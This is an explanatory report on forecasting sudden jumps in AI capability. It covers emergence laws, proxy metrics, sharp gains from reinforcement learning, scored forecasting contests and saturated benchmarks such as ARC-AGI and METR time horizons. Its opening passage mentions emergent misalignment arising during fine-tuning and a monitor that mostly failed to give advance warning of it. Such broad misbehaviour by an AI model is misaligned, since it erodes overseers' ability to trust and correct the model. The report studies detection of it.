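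Other monitors have given no useful advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm for broad misbehaviour that can develop during fine-tuning. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the misbehaviour occurred, the alarm came before the misbehaviour in four, at the same step in 16 and after it in four.

### What each method needs

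Developers already record training loss, which Du and colleagues linked to the onset of some abilities, so it is the easiest signal for them to use. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that equal loss implies equal ability only if the pretraining data stays the same. A developer that changes its data between models therefore can't assume an old loss threshold still applies. The paper also cites research in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

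The probability that a model gives to the correct answer can be more informative than its score. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that this probability tracked small models' progress on school mathematics and programming even when they scored near chance. Measuring it doesn't always help, as the repeated-number task showed. Snell and colleagues also found that the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained when they measured probabilities instead of correct answers.

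Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models expert solutions to hard problems and measured how well the models predicted each next token. This may reveal more about a model's ability than its final answer does, because a model that can't find a solution may still recognise many of its steps. Across 18 models and six hard reasoning tests, the measure's average rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss.

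Patel and colleagues also used early versions of one model to forecast its scores after about 18 times as much training. With the new measure, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using compute. But the new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, all of them multiple-choice tests that did not need long reasoning. The team has not tried it on tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

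Outsiders can make some forecasts from public scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a method that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. They condensed many models' benchmark scores into a few underlying abilities, then related those abilities to scores on harder tasks. Using only weaker models, they predicted stronger models' scores more accurately than forecasts based on compute or model size did, including on some tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

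*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) applies a similar approach to how much AI systems improve over repeated attempts at physical tasks. It finds that public scores carry information about both the size and timing of the gains, but it covers only six systems. The approach also depends on the usual relationships between tests holding, so it would probably have failed on a model like Inkling 2 Small, which did well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

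| Method | What the forecaster needs | Who could use it on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence law (Snell and colleagues) | Saved versions of weaker models, examples of the task | Developer |
| Training loss (Du and colleagues) | Loss measured on unchanged data | Developer |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities, worked solutions | Developer, or an assessor with access |
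| Internal precursor (Howe) | The model's internals throughout training, a known precursor | Developer |
| Public scores (Ruan and colleagues) | Scores of many earlier models on related tests | Anyone, if those tests are public |

### Jumps from a new training method or harness

Most of these methods would have missed the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores in December 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even in March 2026, the newest base models, which are pretrained but do not adapt or reason at length during a test, still did poorly on those puzzles. A forecast based on pretraining could have been right about base models for years without giving any warning of o3's new method.

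Later training can also create differences between models that the usual measures, such as training compute, do not show. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which later training drew out latent abilities, so that models trained with similar amounts of compute differed widely.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is trained to repeat whatever earned a reward, can produce very sharp jumps. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old web game about sorting robots. They rewrote the game in their own programming notation, so the model could not have seen this version before. At the start of training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each test puzzle.

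Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced one. So the researchers first rewarded partly correct programs, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The partial credit showed some progress but was a poor predictor of the breakthrough. When the researchers trained with partial credit alone, the partial-credit score stopped rising after about 100 steps, and the model still solved fewer than one puzzle in 10,000. An observer could not have told from this when the breakthrough would come, or whether it would. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of such plateaus, in which a model that almost never succeeds learns mainly from lucky guesses, then improves quickly once successes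 become frequent enough to guide training.

One recent experiment predicted jumps of this kind before reinforcement learning began. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a game in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the player should switch tools after a few failures. When the models' earlier training had rarely included examples of switching in time, most reinforcement learning runs produced models that switched under either all nine rules in the test or none.

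The training method gives a model a group of attempts at each problem and compares the results. Training on a group can lead the model to switch only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. The researchers used the untrained model's probabilities to calculate how many such groups to expect over the whole run. When the expected number was about 10, the model learned to switch in one run in ten. It learned to switch in half of the runs when the number was 35, and in nine in ten when it was 80. If one group in 200 is likely to contain a success, a run would need 7,000 groups for the model to have an even chance of learning to switch.

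This count also predicted the effect of more training. At one level of rarity, no run had learned to switch within the original budget. When the researchers increased the budget to four and eight times its original size, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, compared with a prediction of 15.1. So a developer who knows the count could forecast an ability before it appears in training.

But the developer would have to know which action to look for and how often it succeeds. Changing the learning rate, the training algorithm or the model's size also moved the 35-group threshold, so a new method would need its own calibration runs. In the Manufactoria experiment, the untrained model had no observed successes to count, and the breakthrough depended on a change in the reward. A developer could not have predicted the effect of that change by counting successes beforehand.

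Howe found a similar weakness in alarms for small image-recognition networks. An alarm that used several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training so that one of those signals no longer tracked progress, the lead fell to zero. A developer that tunes an alarm on its current training method could therefore get no warning after switching to a new method, which is when a jump may be most likely.

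None of these forecasts cover gains from a better harness, because a harness changes neither the model nor its training loss. An internal monitor would have detected no change in GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI's two settings tripled its score on the games. Trying several harnesses on current models is the practical way to anticipate such gains.

### Fluid abstraction and the largest models

None of these forecasting experiments used ARC puzzles or games. The closest evidence on the puzzles is *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), which describes a method tailored to ARC-AGI-1 that reached 71.6% on the public set with an open model. The paper suggests that models often have abilities for such puzzles that ordinary prompting does not bring out. This resembles the hidden ability that Snell and colleagues exposed by fine-tuning. But nobody used the result to fit an emergence law, and it came five months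 after o3's.

Baherwani and colleagues studied a simpler form of rule-finding. Their models saw rows of coloured cells that changed according to one of several rules, and had to infer the current rule from the earlier rows. With longer rows, learning changed from smooth to abrupt. This suggests that larger models could also suddenly gain the ability to find a rule in a long record. The test was much easier than ARC, though, because the rules came from a set that the models had practised.

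A developer could use the approach of Patel and colleagues to check whether the summer jump left an earlier trace in its older models. It could give those models recordings of people playing the ARC-AGI-3 games well, and measure how much probability each model assigned to the player's next move. If that probability rose from one model to the next in early 2026, while scores stayed below 1%, the jump had left a trace. The measure would be noisy, because a player often has several good moves, and models might learn common habits of play without understanding the game.

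An internal alarm would be harder to build. Howe notes that, for the largest models, most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and that developers train such models once, with no blocked runs for comparison. Howe suggests that developers build a library of blocked runs. This would be feasible for an ability like induction, where researchers know what to remove, but nobody knows which training material or component to remove to block fluid abstraction.

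Even a perfect alarm of Howe's kind might give little warning. If the proportional rule carried over to a large model that gained an ability on day 90 of its training, the alarm would go off around day 76. The developer would have about two weeks' notice, and outsiders would have none unless the developer told them.

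## Whether forecasters saw the jumps coming

People outside an AI lab can't inspect a model during training, but they can use published scores and what they know about the companies to predict what will come next. Many have done this publicly, some for prize money. If the scores gave useful warning, people who followed them closely should have at least roughly predicted the jumps.

A forecast can be wrong about direction, size or timing. Someone who expects a score to stay flat when it rises has the direction wrong. Someone who expects 30% by June and sees 60% has the size wrong. If they didn't expect 60% until the following June, they also have the timing wrong by a year, and anyone building safeguards has a year less to do it than the forecast implied.

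Slow early progress on ARC-AGI-1 seems to have misled people about timing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says that the rise from 0% to 5% over four years led many to expect meaningful progress to take years. At that rate, reaching 75% would have taken another 56 years, but o3 got there within months. The survey gives no scored forecasts for this period, so we can't tell from it how many people were wrong or by how much.

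### What the benchmark's designers expected

When ARC Prize announced the o3 result in December 2024, it suggested that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large computing budget. The released o3 later scored 3.0%. The designers were right that the new puzzles would be hard, but a reader who took 30% as the likely score would have greatly overestimated o3's performance. The prediction and the result are only loosely comparable, because the released model differed from the preview and ran at medium effort. The prediction also covered only o3, and later models passed 30% in less than a year.

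ARC Prize gave a better warning in the same announcement. It expected the cost of such results to fall dramatically over the following months and years, and advised readers to plan for AI to compete with human work on these tasks within a "fairly short timeline". A year later, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the preview's best score at a far lower cost. The advice was sound, but nobody could have scored it, because "fairly short" might mean six months or five years. ARC Prize was just as vague in December 2025, when it predicted that refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly checks and improves its answer, would further advance AI reasoning in 2026.

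ARC Prize's clearest mistake was to expect that the number of moves taken in the games would continue to distinguish people from AI. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort and with OpenAI's harness, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

If the designers had been right, models would have won games clumsily at first and then with fewer and fewer moves, and the benchmark would have given better warning. A model that took three times as many moves as a human on every level would score about 11%, and one that took twice as many would score 25%, so observers would have seen a long intermediate stage. ARC Prize still finds this pattern in systems that search by brute force, but the leading models largely skipped that stage.

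François Chollet came closer on timing. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex quotes him as saying he expected a leading model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 "in about a year" when it came out, depending on how much companies targeted it. After Astra's result, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated. Another commenter dates the one-year forecast to February, when Chollet also warned that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark as they had ARC-AGI-2.

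Whether Chollet was wrong by a factor of two depends on the harness. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 99.9% little more than five months after the launch. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7%, and Chollet's year runs until late March 2027, so his original forecast could still be about right. His condition about targeting makes the forecast harder to judge, because outsiders don't know how much any company practised for the games.

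One commenter objected that six months instead of a year is hardly a surprise, since a real surprise usually means being wrong by a factor of ten. That is reasonable for judging Chollet's skill, but less reassuring for safety planning. If a danger arrived when the benchmark was saturated, a government that needed nine months to prepare would have been ready in time had Chollet's original forecast been right. In practice, it would have been almost four months late.

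Chollet also brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article that draws on The Decoder's coverage. The article gives no new date, so the size of the change is unclear. ARC Prize maintains that Astra is not AGI, and had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

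### Contests with scored forecasts

Forecasting contests give better evidence than remarks people recall later, because participants commit to probabilities before anyone knows the answers. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict future scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. A follow-up contest covered scores in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that participants underestimated progress both times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that actual scores on benchmarks such as MATH were so high that participants had thought them very unlikely.

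The two accounts differ on who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds the largest errors among superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) on the platform Hypermind. It rates Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus as the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. People who know the field may therefore learn more from a first surprise, although two rounds are too few to be confident of that.

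The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts making forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI test results, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

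| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some of these forecasts were not errors. For example, an expert who gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance had little reason to be surprised by it. The olympiad forecasts were the most clearly wrong about timing, because both groups thought gold within three years was very unlikely.

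The four results were not independent, because the same general advance in language models raised scores on mathematics, exam and reading tests together. The four misses may therefore amount to one large mistake about how fast language models would improve. Counting them as four separate failures would exaggerate how unreliable forecasters are. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 according to the experts'.

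The experts' advantage on AI did not carry over to the full set of 38 questions, where the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term dangers. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore weak grounds for trusting someone's opinion of what a jump in those scores will lead to.

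### When forecasters expected too much

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

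In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own field, which would also produce false alarms when progress was slow.

Forecasts about AI have sometimes been too high as well. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set of forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction.

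These results may mean that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while public attention and practical effects lag behind. If so, a jump in scores would tend to come before its effects, making an early warning possible. Prieto sees problems with this reading. One computing measure tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference dates. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI had much less economic influence.

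The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. A forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. If recent results had given strong warning, the shorter forecasts should have been clearly better.

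When forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. The true value was then more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The biggest misses, in either direction, were not a matter of close timing, such as a record-breaking paper appearing the day before a deadline. A safety team using these forecasts would therefore have had to prepare for large errors both ways.

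Results from some earlier contests look better. From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, which tracks trends in AI, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the community's average Brier score as 0.146. On a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and always giving the right answer a 62% probability scores about 0.144. Many questions had not yet resolved, so the final average may differ.

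Prieto also examined 34 resolved questions from a series in late 2019 and early 2020, with forecasts by AI safety experts and top Metaculus forecasters. The average log score on the 11 numerical questions was 1.77, and there was no evidence of bias. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions had found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The underestimates on benchmarks are well documented, but they don't justify assuming that every forecast about AI is too low.

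### Whether following the trend helps

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Forecasting Research Institute researchers attribute the rules' success partly to unlikely events that did not happen and to quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores changed quickly, so assuming no change would have failed badly on them. The comparisons cover all 38 questions together, so they don't show how well the trend rule would have done on AI benchmarks.

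On ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's judgement came closer to Astra's score than extending the trend did. The two trend forecasts that an observer could have made on 9 July were 30 and 51 points below Astra's score with the standard harness. Chollet's forecast can be read as a straight line from the launch score to 100% a year later. That line would have reached about 45% by the day of Astra's result, 18 points too low.

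Chollet's forecast may have drawn on scores from an earlier benchmark. He referred to the laboratories' targeting of ARC-AGI-2, where scores had climbed quickly during 2025. How fast scores rose on the last benchmark may be a better guide to progress on the next one than its own scores while they are near the floor. One forecast by one very well-informed person is little evidence for this, and the method would fail if a new benchmark needed an ability that the laboratories did not know how to train.

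A trend forecast on another measure was also too low in 2026. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April, estimated time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The study's median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to saturating the tasks, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

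Following the field closely did not prevent such errors. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's predictions from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for time horizons on software tasks looked clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. This seemed wrong too after a run of new theorems that summer, but on review the author found the case more ambiguous. Forecasts about real achievements can be hard to score, even when the forecaster wants to be strict.

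Both of these cases come from people reviewing their own forecasts. People may be more likely to publish such a review after a surprise, so a collection of them would probably exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. Contests avoid much of this problem because the organisers choose the questions beforehand and score every one that resolves.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who use benchmark trends forecast AI progress better than people who don't. A contest could test this by giving all participants the same questions and news, but showing the benchmark score history to only a random half. If that half did no better, the scores added little to what a well-informed person already knew. Participants would have to agree not to look up the scores, which would be hard to enforce for a famous benchmark but easier for an obscure one.

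The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveys a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly once a month. If such a panel had forecast the best ARC-AGI-3 score in June, July and August 2026, its answers would show whether experts raised their estimates after Opus 5's 30.2% on 24 July or only after Astra's result. A rise in August would mean that the earlier score had served as a warning to people outside the laboratories several weeks before Astra's result.

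## What tests can show once models reach the top score

With OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. A model that learned new games ten times as fast would score about the same, so that score can't show the next jump in capability.

A test becomes less sensitive to differences in ability well before models reach the maximum score. On many tests, scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Suppose six models are equally far apart in ability and score 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The second model scores 23 points higher than the first, but the sixth scores only 3 points higher than the fifth. A model that jumped three steps at once from 88% would reach about 99%, and that 11-point gain is less than half the gain from a single step in the middle of the scale.

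Mistakes in the questions can lower the ceiling further. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem in MMLU, a set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Reasoning models arrived in that period, but someone who watched only MMLU would have noticed nothing unusual.

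Other measurements can still distinguish models with the same score. ARC Prize compared 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, and found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's harness. The number of moves can also keep falling after the score stops rising.

### Gaps in the ARC record

ARC Prize builds a harder test when models master the old one. Even so, the series at times could barely measure the leading models, because models already scored near the top of the old test and the new one either did not exist yet or was too hard for every model.

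| Period | Best score on the older test | Best score on the newer test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 to March 2025 | 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | No newer test |
| March to at least May 2025 | 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, within noise |
| 25 March to 9 July 2026 | 83% to 89% on ARC-AGI-2 | 0.5% to 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| From 3 September 2026 | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness | No newer test at that date |

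The first gap was less serious than it looks, because the o3 that customers received in April 2025 scored at most 53% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test could still rank ordinary products. The gap in 2026 mattered more. For fifteen weeks, ARC-AGI-2 had at most 17 points left to gain, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score was worth less than one game. During those weeks an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and neither test was well suited to showing whether fluid abstraction had also improved.

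Since September, only scores with the standard harness have been able to show further progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with that harness, so scores can rise by at most 21 points.

The games' scoring scale also ends, by design, close to ordinary human performance. Untrained people can finish the games, and finishing in as many moves as a typical successful person earns full marks.

In its September analysis of Astra, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. It named no successor to ARC-AGI-3 and gave no release date. A player can finish each of the current games because it has fixed rules and a definite goal. Inventing faster algorithms has no such end point, so scores on a test of it could keep rising, but someone would have to judge how good each invention was.

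### Turning human working time into a score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead put very easy and very hard tasks into one test. The easiest take a person a few seconds and the hardest take about 30 hours. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation turns the results into a time horizon.

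METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It hires specialists with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions as the models, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half, so one slow person has less influence on the result. Where METR has no reliable timings, it relies mostly on expert estimates.

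It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In the formula, *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

```
chance of success = 1 / ( 1 + e^( −a × log2(h/t) ) )
```

When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. The next table shows an invented model with a horizon of two hours and an *a* of 0.6.

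| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes. That fits the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons at 80% success are about five times shorter than at 50%. It also found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

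A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. A model usually finishes such tasks several times faster, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

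### When models solve the longest tasks

Fitting the curve requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left for locating its limit. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

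METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the model to its page in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of around ten months of progress at the growth rate METR reported in November. A jump worth half a year could therefore have gone unnoticed.

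Adding tasks helps, but it can also change the measured trend. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The new set narrowed the uncertainty intervals for recent models. It also raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Comparing old figures with new ones could therefore make a change in the tasks look like a change in AI capability.

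Timing people on much longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that METR, which pays at least $50 an hour, would spend $8,000 or more to time one person on a 160-hour task. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest measurements on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figures for how long the new tasks take people are mostly estimates.

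On these figures, Astra was close to the trend. A horizon of 16 hours in April, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 41 hours by early September. Over the same months, the best ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7%. The comparison is rough because 16 hours was a minimum for Mythos Preview, but it suggests that the summer's jump in performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games did not happen in every kind of work.

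METR also added tasks that no program can score. In one, models design a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. An early sign of a jump in models' judgment might be only a change from one verbal grade to the next.

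How a test is marked matters because models can do far better on checkable tasks than on ordinary work. Faisal describes a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the time horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times higher for Google and 41 times higher for OpenAI.

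### Placing many benchmarks on one scale

A capability index links many tests and is meant to stay useful after models reach the top score on any one of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale for comparing models over time. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the index's formula, in which *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates similar models.

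```
score = 1 / ( 1 + e^( −a × (C − D) ) )
```

Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *a* in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. This is possible because models have some tests in common, so two models that never took the same hard test can still be compared through an easier one. In this invented example, *a* is 1 throughout and test 1 has a difficulty of zero. The figures in brackets are predictions for tests that a model has not taken.

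| | Test 1 (difficulty 0) | Test 2 (difficulty 2) | Test 3 (difficulty 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 2) | 88% | 50% | (5%) |
| Model B (capability 4) | (98%) | 88% | 27% |

Model A's 88% on test 1 places it two units above that test, and its 50% on test 2 means that test's difficulty equals the model's capability. Model B's 88% on test 2 therefore places it two units above model A, and its 27% on test 3 places that test one unit above model B. Once test 1 saturates, researchers can use tests 2 and 3 to keep measuring capability on the same scale.

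The index still needs at least one test that the best models often fail. On a 100-question test with the same curve, one more right answer would raise a model's estimated capability by 0.04 units near the middle, but by 0.7 units between 98% and 99%. A lucky guess or a faulty question near the top could therefore look like a large advance. Epoch's data are also thin, with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have taken fewer than half of the tests.

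A high index value doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Whether "sudden" depends on the scale

Lewis argues that none of these measures can show how large an advance is. Comparing the sizes of two advances requires a scale with equal intervals, like a thermometer's, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. AI measures mostly just rank models. If one student gets six questions right on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50% better.

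Lewis's clearest example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, whose horizons he gives as 293 and 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the gain of 426 is greater than all earlier progress in AI combined. Measured in doublings, it is only 1.3. Lewis also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks, so this step is worth roughly 8 points. The same step can therefore look like a historic leap or a few months of good progress, depending on the unit used.

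METR might reply that minutes are real units, unlike points on an index. Lewis answers that the time people need grows explosively with difficulty. He could recall answers from the multiplication table much faster than a child who had not yet memorised it could work them out, but he would need weeks with textbooks for an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. Few people would say that the student is thousands of times more able than he is. Exponential growth in the horizon may therefore reflect how people slow down on hard tasks more than how AI improves.

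Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In Lee's figures, GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes and o1's is 40, so part of the apparent leap to reasoning models may come from how little difficulty changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

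The index has a similar weakness, because its intervals come from the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did. If Epoch switched to the straight line, the order of the models would hardly change, but some of the gaps between them would.

Lewis also suspects that changes in the tests produced some of the acceleration that both the index and the time horizon show in 2024. METR's task set combines very short tasks with longer ones, and progress speeds up at the point where the leading models finish the short ones. Benchmarks released in 2024 or later separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Lewis calls this evidence far from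 conclusive, but if he is right, the agreement between the index and the time horizon does not independently confirm the acceleration.

One odd result supports his concern about joining tests. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, even though its record improves. The failures had flattened the fitted curve, and without them it is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

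### Breaks from a measure's own trend

An early-warning system does not need equal intervals, however. It needs to notice when something has changed, and a measure's own history can help with that. The pace of any score depends on two things:

```
points per month = (points per unit of ability) × (units of ability per month)
```

Lewis objects that nobody knows the first factor. But it should change only gradually on a fixed test whose tasks range widely in difficulty. If the pace of a long, steady series suddenly doubles, either ability began to grow faster or someone changed the test, the harness or the mix of models. An observer can check the records to see whether anyone made such a change.

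A trend can also be right when the individual figures are wrong. If METR overestimated every human time by 50%, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertain human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while plausible systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

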